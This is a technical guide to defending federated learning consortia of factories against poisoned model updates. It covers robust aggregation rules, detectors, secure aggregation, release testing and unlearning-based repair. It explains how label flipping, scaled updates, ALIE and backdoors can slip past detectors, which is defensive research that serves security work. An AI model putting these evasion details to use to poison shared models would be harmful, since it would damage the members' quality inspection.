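Platforms change quickly, so a buyer should check the documentation for the exact version it plans to install. The buyer should also ask whether the rule can run with secure aggregation. IBM FL and Flower list both features, but most robust rules need to see each update, which secure aggregation hides.

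### A guide to choosing

The table gives starting points for a consortium that wants to withstand one bad member. "Trusted test data" means checked examples from all the plants, covering every product and defect that matters.

| Members | Similar plants | Very different plants | With trusted test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Norm bounding, to limit the size of the damage | The same | Test each plant's update on the data before using it |
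| 3 or 4 | Median | Norm bounding or centred clipping | FLTrust or FedGreed |
| 5 or 6 | Median or trimmed mean, or Multi-Krum if backdoors are the main concern | Centred clipping, or geometric median with bucketing | FLTrust or FedGreed |
| 7 or more | Trimmed mean or Multi-Krum, with Bulyan as an option | Nearest neighbour mixing followed by a trimmed mean | FLTrust or FedGreed, compared with the rule for the same group without test data |

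Plain averaging is also worth considering when the plants are very different and the main concern is wrong labels. Label flipping has a limited effect on an average, and a robust rule may do more harm by discarding honest updates than good by discarding the bad one. Averaging offers no protection against a plant that alters its update directly, so it makes sense only where the consortium controls the training software at each site, or at least combines averaging with norm bounding.

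The consortium also has to choose f. The rule may let bad updates through if f is too low, and it discards more honest ones if f is too high. With five members, f = 2 turns the trimmed mean into the median and rules out Krum. Most small groups can plan for only one bad member, so a contractor with access to two plants could defeat the rule.

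## Detecting a bad update, including when updates are encrypted

Detection means trying to identify which participant is sending bad updates, so that the server can leave out its updates and someone can look for the cause at the plant. A robust combining rule limits the damage without identifying the participant. Detection is harder because the server has to judge the participant without seeing its data.

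### What the server can measure

The simplest signals are an update's size and its direction compared with the others. The server can measure direction with the cosine, as FLTrust does, but using the participants' median update as the reference. In the table, the median update is (1, 1), with a length of 1.41.

| Sender | Update | Length | Cosine with the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant that multiplies its update by ten | (10, 10) | 14.1 | 1.00 |
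| Plant that reverses its update | (−1, −1) | 1.41 | −1.00 |
| Plant that flips the labels of one class | (1, 0.2) | 1.02 | 0.83 |
| Honest plant with an unusual product | (0.2, 1) | 1.02 | 0.83 |

A size limit catches only the tenfold update, and a check for opposite directions catches only the reversed one. The label flipper and the honest plant score the same on both checks. Real updates have far more parameters, so a detector has more to compare, but an attacker also has more places to hide a change. In *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*, Shome and Eiers (2026) point out that attackers can keep an update's values, distances and direction plausible and still damage the model.

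Clustering groups similar updates together. Mármol Campos and colleagues convert each update into a string of letters, which removes small fluctuations, then group the strings by similarity. If more than one group appears, their system splits the participants in two and treats the smaller group as suspicious. This can expose attackers who work together, but two honest plants that make the same unusual product can also form a small group. If the attackers are in the majority, the method flags the honest plants.

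A server can also compare each participant's updates with its earlier ones. Mármol Campos and colleagues describe FLDetector, which predicts a participant's next update from its past updates and looks for large prediction errors. This should help when an intruder takes over an honest plant halfway through training, but a plant that has used swapped label codes from the first day may never show a sudden change.

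Loss on trusted test data measures harm directly, so it can catch a bad update that looks normal in every other way. It misses damage that the test data doesn't cover, including a backdoor whose trigger isn't in the data. Like FLTrust, it also penalises honest plants whose products are missing from the data.

Shome and Eiers try to detect bad updates by having the server compress each one with a lossy method, then measure how much detail was lost and how small the result is. With 9 of 25 participants malicious, their defence gave the best accuracy in 7 of 18 tests and came within 1.7 percentage points of the best in the others. The tests left out backdoors, and all honest participants had similar data, so the results give little evidence of how the defence would perform across plants with different products.

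### MUD-HoG's short and long memory

*Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need* (Gupta, Luo and colleagues, 2022) introduces MUD-HoG, which combines several of these signals to separate attackers from honest participants with poor data, such as blurred images. In each round, the server works as follows.

1. It calculates two histories for every participant. The short history is the average of the last three updates, and the long history is the sum of all updates so far.
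2. It finds the median of the short histories and flags any participant whose own short history points more than 90 degrees away from it. This catches reversed updates.
3. It clusters the remaining short histories. The smaller cluster may contain both attackers who add noise to their updates and honest participants with poor data. The server measures how far each member lies from the median of the larger cluster, finds the widest gap between these distances, and flags everyone beyond it as an attacker.
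4. It divides the remaining long histories into two groups and flags the smaller group as targeted attackers, for example label flippers.
5. It compares the directions of the short histories that are left, again looks for the widest gap, and marks the participants beyond it as unreliable.
6. It excludes the attackers and gives unreliable participants half their normal weight.

The server reaches a firm verdict only after flagging a participant in two consecutive rounds, so the earliest verdict comes in round 4. It needs to store only the last three updates and the running sum.

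The running sum helps because a small push in a constant direction adds up, while random variation partly cancels. Suppose an honest plant's update to one parameter averages 1.0 and a label flipper's averages 0.5, both with a standard deviation of 2 between rounds. In a three-round average, the difference between them is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1.15, so the difference is too small to stand out from the noise. In a sum over 64 rounds, the difference is 32, twice the standard deviation of 16. However, a lasting difference between two honest plants adds up in the same way.

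Gupta and colleagues tested MUD-HoG on images of digits and clothing, with 40 participants. As the malicious share rose from 12.5% to 47.5%, accuracy fell by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points, compared with 9 to 13 points for the geometric median. The best competing rule on each dataset was never more than 1.5 points behind MUD-HoG, so the gain over a well-chosen combining rule was small. When 27.5% of participants were malicious, the server identified reversed and noisy updates in round 4 and participants who flipped labels between rounds 4 and 6.

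The method has a serious weakness when a consortium has no attacker. Step 4 always produces two groups, and the published procedure never checks whether they really differ. If five honest plants reached that step, the server would exclude one or two of them. The paper's tests could not reveal this problem because at least five of the 40 participants were malicious in every run. Losing even one honest member harms a small group, such as the five simulated factories to which Ahmmed and colleagues applied a version of MUD-HoG. A consortium should require a minimum distance between the groups before excluding anyone, and test that threshold on rounds in which all plants are known to be honest.

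Gupta and colleagues also assume that attackers act in every round, and they did not design the method for backdoors.

### Reputations and learned baselines

Younesi, Kiss and colleagues (2025), in *FLARE*, replace the verdict with a reputation between 0 and 1. The server calculates it from three scores:

- Consistency compares the direction of a participant's update with the average of its own earlier updates.
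- The anomaly score is 1 for an update close to the others in that round and falls quickly once the distance passes a limit.
- The behaviour score rewards regular participation and steady response times.

Every participant starts with a score of 0.5, gains 0.05 for an acceptable round and loses 0.15 for a suspicious one. Updates from participants who score above a moving threshold count fully, those from participants between half the threshold and the threshold count partly, and the rest are ignored. The threshold rises as the model settles, when honest updates should vary less.

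With these steps, an attacker that misbehaves in one round out of four keeps its reputation level, because three good rounds make up for one bad one. Younesi and colleagues tested an attacker that was active 30% of the time. Even if the server recognised every attack, this attacker's reputation would fall by an average of only 0.01 per round, taking 25 rounds to drop from 0.5 to 0.25. It is unclear how much these steps matter in practice, because the published algorithm also recalculates the reputation from the three scores in every round.

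The behaviour score needs to be used carefully in factories, because a plant that closes for two weeks of maintenance or has a poor network connection would lose reputation even though its updates are sound.

In tests with 100 participants, ten of them per round, partial weights raised the model's accuracy at classifying small photographs from 76.7% to 85.1% when 30% of participants sent random noise. During tuning, the system reached an F1 score of 0.92 for identifying malicious participants.

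Their later table of detection scores is hard to interpret. It gives an F1 score of 0.958 for digits in a run with no attackers to detect, so the score may measure how well the model classified images instead. Either way, the score on photographs fell to 0.293 and the model's loss more than doubled under ALIE, an attack in which colluding participants keep their updates within the normal range of honest ones.

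Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025), in *GShield*, have the server learn what normal updates look like during several "safe" rounds, in which they assume that nobody attacks. The server measures how similar the updates are, keeps the larger of two clusters, and records the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its similarity scores. In later rounds it accepts an update only if

|similarity − μ| / σ ≤ chosen limit

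If honest scores followed a normal distribution, a limit of 2.58 would wrongly reject 1% of honest updates.

The test had 50 participants, half of whom took part in each round, and the attackers flipped the labels of one class. The table shows recall for that class in a network traffic dataset after five safe rounds.

| Malicious participants | GShield | Median | Trimmed mean | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
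| 5% | 79.5% | 35.3% | 14.6% | 36.1% |
| 10% | 88.4% | 79.9% | 76.0% | 60.2% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The advantage at 25% is striking, but in the same table all four methods did better with 10% malicious participants than with 5%, and the trimmed mean improved by 61 points. More attackers should not help, so chance or some other feature of the runs probably affected the results. On a second traffic dataset, with 25% malicious participants, GShield reached 83.7% and the other rules between 53% and 60%. Its checks took 0.12 to 0.36 seconds, compared with at most 0.04 seconds for the median or trimmed mean, but neither delay would matter to a group of plants.

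The safe rounds are the weak point. If a plant has swapped its label codes before training begins, its updates may become part of the baseline. An honest plant that introduces a new product after the safe rounds will depart from the baseline for a legitimate reason.

### Three causes of the same update

Suppose a shared model for metal printing marks a part as faulty if the melt pool gets hotter than 2,000 °C. Each of these plants could send an update that raises the limit by the same amount:

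- One plant's sensor has drifted and reads 100 °C too high, so good parts appear to reach 2,100 °C.
- Another plant has switched to an alloy that prints well at up to 2,100 °C.
- A poisoner has labelled overheated parts, up to 2,100 °C, as good.

The server cannot distinguish the three cases from the updates alone, yet each needs a different response. It should ignore updates from the plant with the miscalibrated sensor until the sensor is recalibrated, and it should exclude the poisoner. The update from the plant with the new alloy contains valid information, but the model may need the alloy as an extra input so that it does not pass overheated parts at other plants.

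Timing can help distinguish poisoning from legitimate changes. Drift usually grows slowly, and a new alloy arrives on a known date, but a poisoner could imitate either pattern. Trusted test data helps only if it already includes the new alloy. As a compromise, MUD-HoG halves the weight of an "unreliable" plant, but this would also halve the influence of the only plant with data on the alloy.

Differences between honest participants' data can do about as much damage as an attack. In *Structural impact of non-IID heterogeneity on federated behavioral anomaly detection*, Robalino-Díaz, Cabrera-Andrade and colleagues (2026) used federated averaging with ten honest participants to train a model to find anomalies in data from industrial and medical devices. The table compares the result with a model trained on all the data in one place.

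| | Trained in one place | Federated |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.993 | 0.530 |
| Ranking quality (AUC) | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Missed anomalies | 101 | 7,246 |
| False alarms | 484 | 14 |

AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen anomaly a higher score than a randomly chosen normal record. The federated model ranked the records just as well, but it scored nearly half of the anomalies below the fixed alarm threshold of 0.5. A lower threshold would probably have caught many of them.

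Most of the loss occurred at the two participants with medical data, where 95% of the records were anomalies. Recall there was 0.290, compared with 0.917 on the industrial data. It also swung widely during training, falling from 0.999 in round 12 to 0.409 in round 13. An operator could reasonably suspect sabotage after such a drop, even though all the participants were honest. Checking AUC alongside recall would have shown that the threshold was more likely the problem.

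The study has some flaws. One participant has 20,880 records in one table but only 192 test records in another, although the researchers say they set aside 20% for testing. The model's inputs also include the share of anomalous events in each record, which nearly reveals the correct answer and may have raised the AUC. The researchers did not run a detector, so their results show that honest data can have effects similar to an attack's, but not how often a detector would flag an honest plant.

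### Counting false alarms

Even a small error rate produces many accusations. If a detector wrongly flags honest plants 1% of the time, 20 honest plants over 50 rounds would receive

20 × 50 × 0.01 = 10 wrongful flags

If these false flags fell at random, each plant would have a 0.99⁵⁰ = 61% chance of avoiding them all, so about eight of the 20 would receive at least one. A consortium that expelled members after a single flag would lose about 40% of them even if none were attackers.

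Requiring flags in two consecutive rounds cuts the expected number of wrongful verdicts from random errors to about 20 × 49 × 0.01² = 0.1 over the whole training run. But the rule does little to protect a plant that is always unusual. If a new alloy triggered the detector in half of all rounds, the plant would be flagged twice in a row after six rounds on average.

How likely a flag is to be correct also depends on how common bad plants are. Suppose one such consortium in ten has a bad plant, and the detector flags that plant in 90% of rounds. Ten consortia would produce 45 correct flags and about 100 false ones, so only 31% of flags would be correct. A flag is therefore a reason to investigate, and the server can reduce the plant's weight or hold back its updates in the meantime.

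### What to check before excluding a plant

An investigator, ideally someone whom all members agreed on in advance, should look for ordinary causes first.

1. **The transfer.** Did the server receive the update that the plant sent, for the right round and from the right software version? Does the reported number of examples match the plant's records?
2. **Production.** Did a new product, material, tool or supplier arrive shortly before the first flag?
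3. **Sensors.** Do readings agree with a reference instrument? Has a camera moved, or a unit changed?
4. **Labels.** Does the plant use the same class codes as everyone else? A second inspector should relabel a random sample without seeing the original labels. If 5% of labels are wrong, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. The sample should come from the suspicious class if the flag concerns only one, since errors in a rare class could easily escape a general sample.
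5. **The calculation.** Can the investigator reproduce the update by retraining from the stored data, settings and random seed? Small numerical differences are normal.
6. **Access.** Do the logs show unfamiliar log-ins, bulk edits to labels or changes to the training software?
7. **The effect.** What happens to recall for each type of defect, at every plant, when the server trains with and without this plant's updates?

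The retraining test separates two kinds of attack. If retraining on the stored data does not reproduce the update, someone may have altered the update itself. If it does, the training software probably worked correctly, but the data may still be poisoned, because retraining on the same flipped labels reproduces the bad update. The investigator therefore needs to check the labels even when the updates match.

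These checks require the plant to keep its training data, settings and logs. The contract should specify for how long, since a flag based on a running sum may concern rounds from weeks ago. The plant should also see the evidence and have a chance to explain it. A legitimate cause, such as a new alloy, can lead to a better model if the other plants expect to use the same material later.

### Why secure aggregation blocks these checks

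All the detectors above require access to each participant's update. Secure aggregation deliberately prevents this access because updates can reveal private data. Its basic method is to add random numbers, called masks, to the updates so that the masks cancel when the updates are summed.

Suppose plants A, B and C want to send updates of 1, 2 and −9 for one parameter. Each pair agrees on a secret mask, which one plant adds to its update and the other subtracts. The masks are 50 for A and B, 20 for A and C, and 70 for B and C.

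| Plant | True update | Masks | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +50 + 20 | 71 |
| B | 2 | −50 + 70 | 22 |
| C | −9 | −20 − 70 | −99 |
| Sum | −6 | 0 | −6 |

The server learns that the sum is −6 and the average is −2. It cannot tell that C is responsible, because the same three messages would arrive if every plant's update had been −2 and the masks had been 50, 23 and 74. The median of the true updates would then be −2 instead of 1, so the server can't calculate the median from the messages. The median of the masked numbers, 22, is meaningless. Real systems draw masks from a very large range, so that even the size of a message gives no information about the update.

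When updates are encrypted, the server can't check whether one is too large, points the wrong way or differs from the sender's earlier ones. *ByzSFL* (2025) notes that encryption complicates even norm bounding, one of the simplest checks, which limits the size of each update. The server can still average encrypted updates, but plain averaging doesn't protect the model from poisoned ones.

Other forms of encryption do let a server calculate a median on hidden values, but this takes a lot of computation. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026) explain in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* that an ordinary program sorts numbers by comparing two of them and using the result to decide the next step. On protected data that decision would leak information, so the program has to carry out the longest possible calculation every time. It would have to do this for each of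 the model's parameters, which often number in the millions.

Adding random noise to updates gives weaker protection but still allows detection. FLARE adds this noise and calculates its reputations from the noisy updates. Younesi and colleagues report that accuracy was slightly higher with the noise than without it, by 1.8 percentage points in one test. One would normally expect noise to reduce accuracy, so the result is poor evidence that updates can be kept private without losing accuracy.

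### Checking updates without seeing them

A zero-knowledge proof lets a participant convince the server that a hidden value meets a condition, such as an update staying within an agreed size, without revealing the value. *RoFL* (2021) adds such proofs to secure aggregation and finds that size limits make attacks much harder but do not stop all of them. In the three-plant example, a limit of 2 would prevent C from sending −9, but C could still send −2, which would give an average of 0.33 instead of the 1.5 that A and B propose. A plant that trains normally on flipped labels could also pass the check.

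Systems that use these proofs have become faster. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) presents a system in which malicious participants can affect the sum only by choosing a false value within the permitted range. Each sum takes three exchanges of messages between the server and participants, compared with 9 to 13 in the best earlier system with the same protection when there are 1,000 participants. Participants do about 1.6 times as much computation as in that earlier system, but the server does less, and shorter waits can make calculating a sum up to 8.9 times faster. Each extra participant adds only a few milliseconds to the server's work.

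Ma and colleagues chose settings for large groups in which at most 5% of participants are corrupt and at most 5% drop out. In a consortium of five plants, one corrupt plant is 20% of the participants, so a group that small could not simply copy these settings. They also assume that the server follows the protocol, even if its operator tries to learn what the updates contain.

Members can also test each other's updates on their own data. In *SLVR* (2025), several computers jointly check the participants' updates while keeping both the updates and the test data hidden. The system compares each update's size with a multiple of the median size. It then measures how the update changes the model's accuracy on other members' test data and turns the changes into a score. This avoids the need for a central test set, and the tests cover a rare product as long as its maker is among the testers. The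 drawback is that the computers must jointly run the model on hidden data for many pairs of members.

Another approach is to use trusted hardware, where a protected area inside a processor decrypts the updates, runs the detector or combining rule, and releases only the result. Lesaignoux and colleagues mention SEAR as one such system. Because the protected area works on decrypted updates, it can calculate medians or keep MUD-HoG's histories without computationally intensive cryptography. But the members have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and a flaw in the chip could expose every update at once.

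A consortium with enough members can also check sums for small groups. Suppose nine plants stand in a grid of three rows and three columns, and secure aggregation gives the server the sum for each row and each column. Eight plants send 1 and one sends −9:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | hidden | hidden | hidden | 3 |
| Row 2 | hidden | hidden | hidden | 3 |
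| Row 3 | hidden | hidden | hidden | −7 |
| Column sum | 3 | −7 | 3 | −1 |

The two low sums meet at row 3, column 2, which points to the bad plant. Every plant has to mask and send its update twice, which roughly doubles communication. Two bad plants in different rows and columns would leave four suspects, and an unusual honest plant would stand out like a bad one.

This method also sacrifices some privacy. The server cannot work out the nine separate updates from the six sums alone, but if two plants in the same row shared their updates with it, it could work out the third. It could also work out all nine if it regrouped the same updates often enough. With five plants, the groups would be too small to offer much secrecy.

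Lesaignoux and colleagues address the opposite problem, a server that departs from the agreed procedure. Their server sees every update, removes those whose direction differs too much from the rest, and publishes a zero-knowledge proof that it followed the procedure. Members or an outside auditor can check the proof without seeing the updates. Creating and checking the proofs took minutes at the scale they tested, and accuracy under attack fell by less than 4% on average. This would suit competitors who accept that a neutral operator sees their updates but want to be sure that it doesn't favour anyone.

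The proofs also hide which participants the server rejected, and how many. Lesaignoux and colleagues see this as an advantage, because an attacker gets less feedback about how far it can go. But if the server rejected an honest plant's updates in every round because of a new product, the consortium would need a separate, private way to tell that plant.

### What a signature proves

A digital signature shows that an update came from the holder of a particular secret key and that nobody has changed it since. In *PQ-FLCom*, Castiglione, Loia and colleagues (2026) built a version for industrial federated learning that should also resist quantum computers. The participant calculates a short fingerprint of its update, signs the fingerprint with its secret key and sends the signature with the update. The server recalculates the fingerprint and checks the signature with the participant's public key.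 If someone has altered even one number on the way, the check fails and the server discards the update.

In a test without signatures, ten participants trained an image classifier over 30 rounds. Average accuracy was 93.1% with no attack, 60.6% when an attacker on the network added noise to 30% of the updates, and 27.3% when the attacker altered all of them. The attacker had no valid key, so signatures would have exposed every change.

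But like a certificate on the network link, a signature proves only who sent the update, not that it is sound. A plant whose training labels are swapped signs its bad update with a valid key, and so does an intruder who controls the plant's training computer. Castiglione and colleagues say that such senders require other defences, such as robust aggregation or anomaly detection. An attacker can also pass the check by resending an old update with its valid signature, unless the signed message includes the round number.

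Signatures still help an investigator because a plant cannot easily deny having sent an update it signed. With secure aggregation, however, the signature covers only a masked version of the update. The consortium can therefore have each plant also sign a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the true update without revealing it. If a problem appears later, the plant can open the commitment for the investigator alone, who can then check that the update is the original and try to reproduce it from the plant's data.

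## Releasing, withdrawing and repairing the shared model

A poisoned model does no harm on the factory floor until a plant installs it, so a consortium can treat each new shared model as a candidate that every plant tests before installing it. Kuo and colleagues say that cross-silo projects still need tools for monitoring, testing and versioning, so the procedure below is a design to work towards rather than common practice.

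### From a finished round to a model in use

1. The server fixes a candidate, gives it a version number and signs it. Each plant can then check that it has the same file as the others.
2. Each plant tests the candidate on held-out data, meaning examples that it never used for training. It records recall for each type of defect and the share of good parts rejected.
3. The plant runs its current model on the same examples, along with a fixed older version. If each release lost one point of recall, ten releases could each look acceptable next to the one before and still cost ten points.
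4. The candidate runs on the live line without acting on its output. An inspector checks the parts on which it disagrees with the current model, and a random sample of the parts that both passed.
5. One line installs the candidate first, and the others follow if its results hold up.
6. Each plant accepts or refuses the candidate for its own lines. A plant that refuses keeps its current model and can still take part in the next round.

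The fourth step can reveal a bad model quickly. On the earlier example line, which produces 100 defective parts a day, the current model catches 95. A candidate with 60% recall would pass at least 35 parts a day that the current model rejects.

The held-out test data also needs protection. An insider who flips labels in both the training and test data can make a poisoned model look accurate, because the model reproduces the same wrong labels. A second inspector should label the test data, and the staff who prepare the training data should not be able to edit it. Plants should not rely on each other's test results either, since a bad participant can report false figures.

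### How large a fall 100 defects can reveal

Suppose a plant holds out 100 defective parts and knows from long use that its current model has a recall of 95%. An equally good candidate would miss five of the parts on average, but the number varies by chance. The probability of exactly k misses is

P(k) = C(100, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k parts out of 100. Adding up these probabilities gives a 6.3% chance of nine or more misses and a 2.8% chance of ten or more. A plant that wants to reject a sound candidate less than 5% of the time should therefore set its limit at ten misses, which is a measured recall of 90%.

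A measured fall of five points is thus the smallest that the plant can distinguish from chance. A real fall of five points will often go unnoticed, however, because the candidate may be lucky in the test:

| Candidate's true recall | Average misses | Chance of ten or more misses |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 3% |
| 90% | 10 | 55% |
| 88% | 12 | 77% |
| 85% | 15 | 94% |

The true fall must be seven or eight points to have a four in five chance of being noticed. Detecting a five-point fall with the same reliability takes about 180 defective parts. The plant in the first section, with only 50 defective boards, could not reliably detect a fall of either size.

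Comparing both models on the same parts makes the test more sensitive. Suppose the candidate misses five defective parts that the current model caught, and catches none that the current model missed. If the models were equally good, the probability of all five differences favoring the current model would be 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If the candidate also catches two defective parts that the current model missed, nine new misses are needed for similarly strong evidence that the candidate is worse.

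The test is much weaker for a single type of defect. If 20 of the 100 parts have weak solder joints, the limit is four misses out of 20, and a model whose recall had really fallen to 80% would reach that limit only 59% of the time. Five plants with 20 such parts each could combine their counts without sharing images. False alarms are easier to measure because good parts are plentiful. Among 10,000 good parts, a rise in the rejection rate from 1% to 1.3% would usually show.

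### Why a backdoor can pass

An untargeted attack will show up in the overall test result if it lowers performance enough. A targeted attack, or a plant with swapped label codes, shows up in the recall for the affected class if the test set has enough examples of that class. A backdoor may not change either figure.

*Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two models trained on handwritten digits, one with a backdoor and one trained without the malicious participants. Both were 97.8% accurate on ordinary images, but the trigger worked 99.8% of the time in the backdoored model and 0.3% of the time in the other. On small photographs, accuracy was 83.9% with the backdoor and 84.5% without the malicious participants. A plant testing on 100 held-out defects would not notice a difference of 0.6 points.

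A larger test set won't reveal a backdoor unless some of its images contain the trigger, and running the candidate model on the live line will reveal one only if the trigger appears while someone is checking. A plant can widen the test by changing the lighting in images of known defective parts, or adding stamps, stickers and scratches, and seeing whether the verdict changes. This could expose a crude trigger or an accidental one, such as an inspection stamp that the model has learned to associate with good parts, but the plant can't try every possible mark.

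### Withdrawing a model already in use

When a plant finds a problem after release, it should return to the last version that passed its tests and warn the other plants the same day. Any copies that plants have fine-tuned from the bad version on local data should be withdrawn too. The plants also have to check the parts that the bad version passed. If each part's record includes the model version and the image, a plant can run an older model on the stored images and reinspect only the parts on which it disagrees with the bad version.

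Excluding the bad participant from future rounds does not remove its earlier updates from the shared model (*FedTrident*, 2026, on a system for classifying road conditions). Some of the damage fades as honest plants keep training, but a backdoor can last for hundreds of rounds.

The simplest repair is to continue training from an earlier version. The server only needs to have kept the past shared models, so this also works with secure aggregation. It is hard to know how far back to go because the server doesn't know in which round the attack began (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022, *FedRecover*). If an investigator can date the fault, for instance to the day someone replaced a sensor, the consortium can go back to the version before it. But if a plant swapped labels from the first round, only the untrained starting model is clean.

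Researchers judge other repairs against retraining from scratch without the bad participant. Retraining doesn't require the server to have stored any updates, but the honest plants must still have their data and have time for another full run. This is often practical with a handful of plants, though it may not be with phones.

Retraining works only if the consortium has found all the poison. Schoepf and Foster (2024) explain in *Potion* that any poison left in the data puts the trigger into the new model as well. In the *Corrective Machine Unlearning* experiments with 1% of the training data manipulated, retraining without 80% of the manipulated examples was not enough to undo the damage. Both studies concern ordinary, centralised training, but they suggest that leaving out a bad plant's entire dataset is safer than deleting only the records known to be bad. Doing so also removes the plant's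 good data from training.

### Estimating the clean model from stored updates

FedRecover was an early attempt to avoid full retraining. The server keeps every shared model and every participant's update. After removing the bad participants, it restarts from the initial model and estimates most of the honest participants' new updates instead of requesting them.

Simply replaying the honest participants' old updates does not repair the model, because they were responding to a poisoned model. In the earlier one-parameter example, one plant in five held the model at 0.6, and each honest plant sent +0.04 in every round to pull it back towards 1. Replaying only the honest updates would raise the parameter by 0.04 per round, past 1 and without limit. In *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) tried plain replay on handwritten digits, and the repaired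 models got 85% to 90% of images wrong.

FedRecover corrects each stored update for the difference between the two models:

estimated update = stored update + slope × (repaired model − old model)

The slope is the rate at which a participant's update changes as the model changes. In the example it is −0.1. In round 3 the poisoned model was at 0.924 and each honest plant sent +0.0076. If the repaired model is already at 1, each honest plant's estimated update is 0.0076 − 0.1 × 0.076 = 0, which is correct.

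In a neural network, the slope is a matrix with one row and one column for every parameter. FedRecover approximates its effect from rounds in which participants send exact updates. Because the approximation errors build up, the method requires exact updates in the first 20 rounds, every tenth round after that, the last five rounds, and whenever an estimate is unusually large. Over 2,000 rounds, participants compute exact updates in at least 222, which cuts their work by up to 89%.

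In one of Cao and colleagues' tests, 40 of 100 participants planted a backdoor that worked every time. Both FedRecover and retraining cut its success rate to 1% and left a 7% error rate on ordinary images, but FedRecover required 88% less work from participants than retraining did. The paper proves that the repaired model stays close to a retrained one, but only for bowl-shaped loss functions, which neural networks do not have.

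Later papers found several weaknesses:

- **Storage.** FedRecover needed up to 200 GB in Cao and colleagues' tests. Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, proposed a method called Crab that keeps only the most influential rounds and participants. It restarts from the latest stored model that the bad participants had not affected much, instead of from the beginning.
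- **Time.** In Zhao and colleagues' test with 20 participants, FedRecover took 790 seconds, compared with 376 for Crab and 406 for full retraining. FedRecover saves work for the participants by giving more to the server, which is useful for phones but less so for plants.
- **Attacks during the repair.** Wang and colleagues let undetected participants attack while FedRecover was running. With plain averaging, the backdoor still worked 98% of the time afterwards, although the model misclassified only 4% of ordinary images.

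Cao and colleagues had also tested undetected attackers, including some that scaled up their backdoor updates to counter the repair, and FedRecover usually still worked. In the test by Wang and colleagues, the attackers instead tried to keep the repaired model close to the poisoned one. Using the median or trimmed mean during the repair cut their backdoor's success to 2% or 3%. The median did not stop an untargeted attack, which left an error rate of 39%. A repair is another training run, so its updates need the same checks, and the repaired model needs the same acceptance tests.

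Storing every update is a smaller problem for plants than for phone networks. An image model with 11 million parameters takes about 45 MB, so keeping the updates from five plants over 200 rounds would take 45 GB, plus 9 GB for the shared models. But the server must have access to each individual update to store it, which rules out secure aggregation, and anyone who later broke into the server could try to reconstruct private data from the stored updates.

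### Newer unlearning methods

Federated unlearning removes one participant's influence from a trained model without full retraining. Much of the research aims to meet privacy requests, but consortia can also use it to remove the effects of poisoned updates.

The most direct repair is to subtract the bad participant's past contributions, as FedTrident does. It becomes less accurate the longer the attack lasts, because honest plants' updates have been counteracting the attack and remain in the model after the subtraction. In the one-parameter example, subtracting the fifth plant's contributions after three rounds would bring the model to 1.01, where the correct value is 1. After 50 rounds, subtraction alone would bring it to 2.28.

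*FedUP* (2025) sets selected model weights to zero, then runs a few more rounds with the honest participants to restore what the model lost. It describes the number of rounds needed as hard to estimate.

Zhao and colleagues' method, FAUN, needs only the bad participants' last ten updates and a small clean dataset on the server. It averages the updates to find the harmful direction, uses the clean data to exaggerate that direction, and removes the result from the model over ten rounds of training. Forty ordinary rounds follow. The repair took 124 seconds, and was faster than retraining because it ran 50 rounds instead of 200. The backdoor's success rate fell to 0.5%, and accuracy was 97.3%, compared with 97.8% after retraining. If an attacker stopped well before being detected, the last ten updates might contain nothing harmful. The published formulas subtract the change chosen to raise the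 error on clean data, so the signs are worth checking before implementing the method.

In *Not All Retained Clients Are Equal*, Nguyen and Pham (2026) compared several methods for repairing a shared model after one of 64 participants had flipped its labels. Their own method, PDF, keeps a short summary of each participant's updates during training. It then retrains for 20 rounds with the 25 participants whose updates were most useful to the shared model and least like the bad participant's. The table shows results on small photographs in ten classes. They measured accuracy on the remaining participants' data, and the PDF row uses the setting that favours accuracy.

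| Method | Accuracy, very uneven data | Accuracy, more even data | Data sent, including original training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 55.3% | 86.9% | 845 GB |
| PDF | 57.1% | 84.1% | 259 GB |
| FOUL | 52.1% | 82.7% | 329 GB |
| FUSED | 49.9% | 83.6% | 217 GB |
| GDFA | 38.6% | 69.3% | 215 GB |
| FedRecovery | 37.1% | 46.8% | 215 GB |
| Exact-Fun | 23.1% | 52.4% | 423 GB |
| CONDA | 14.7% | 9.0% | 215 GB |
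| FedEraser | 9.7% | 24.7% | 236 GB |

The original training seems to account for about 215 GB. The repair alone would then have taken about 630 GB with full retraining and 45 GB with PDF. PDF would save much less in a consortium of five plants, because there are few honest members to leave out.

Several of the faster methods ruined the model. In their worst cases, FedEraser and CONDA did no better than guessing. Yet FedEraser reached 95.3% accuracy in Zhao and colleagues' test on digits, so a good result on an easy task is weak evidence of how well a method will work elsewhere. According to *Federated Unlearning in the Wild* (2025), researchers have tested most methods only on artificial splits of the data.

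Research on centralised training is also discouraging. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2025) concludes that current unlearning methods offer limited benefit over retraining. *MUBox* (2025) finds that their success varies greatly with the type and setting of the attack, even when the model's owner knows which data is poisoned.

### Checking that the damage is gone

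A repaired model can score low on predicting the removed participant's labels because it classifies everything poorly, yet many studies treat a low score as successful forgetting. In Nguyen and Pham's most uneven test, the model repaired with FedEraser scored only 4.2% on the bad participant's flipped labels, but it had also lost nearly all ability to classify anyone's images.

A model can also score well on a participant's data without having been trained on it. *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (2026) describes models retrained without one of ten participants that still classified about 80% of its data correctly, presumably because the other nine participants' data contained the same patterns. The paper also rejects the distance between two models' parameters as a test, partly because retraining is itself random. Members have a further problem if someone else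 runs the repair, because participants have no reliable way to verify that an influence has gone, according to *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (Nguyen, Tuler de Oliveira and colleagues, 2025).

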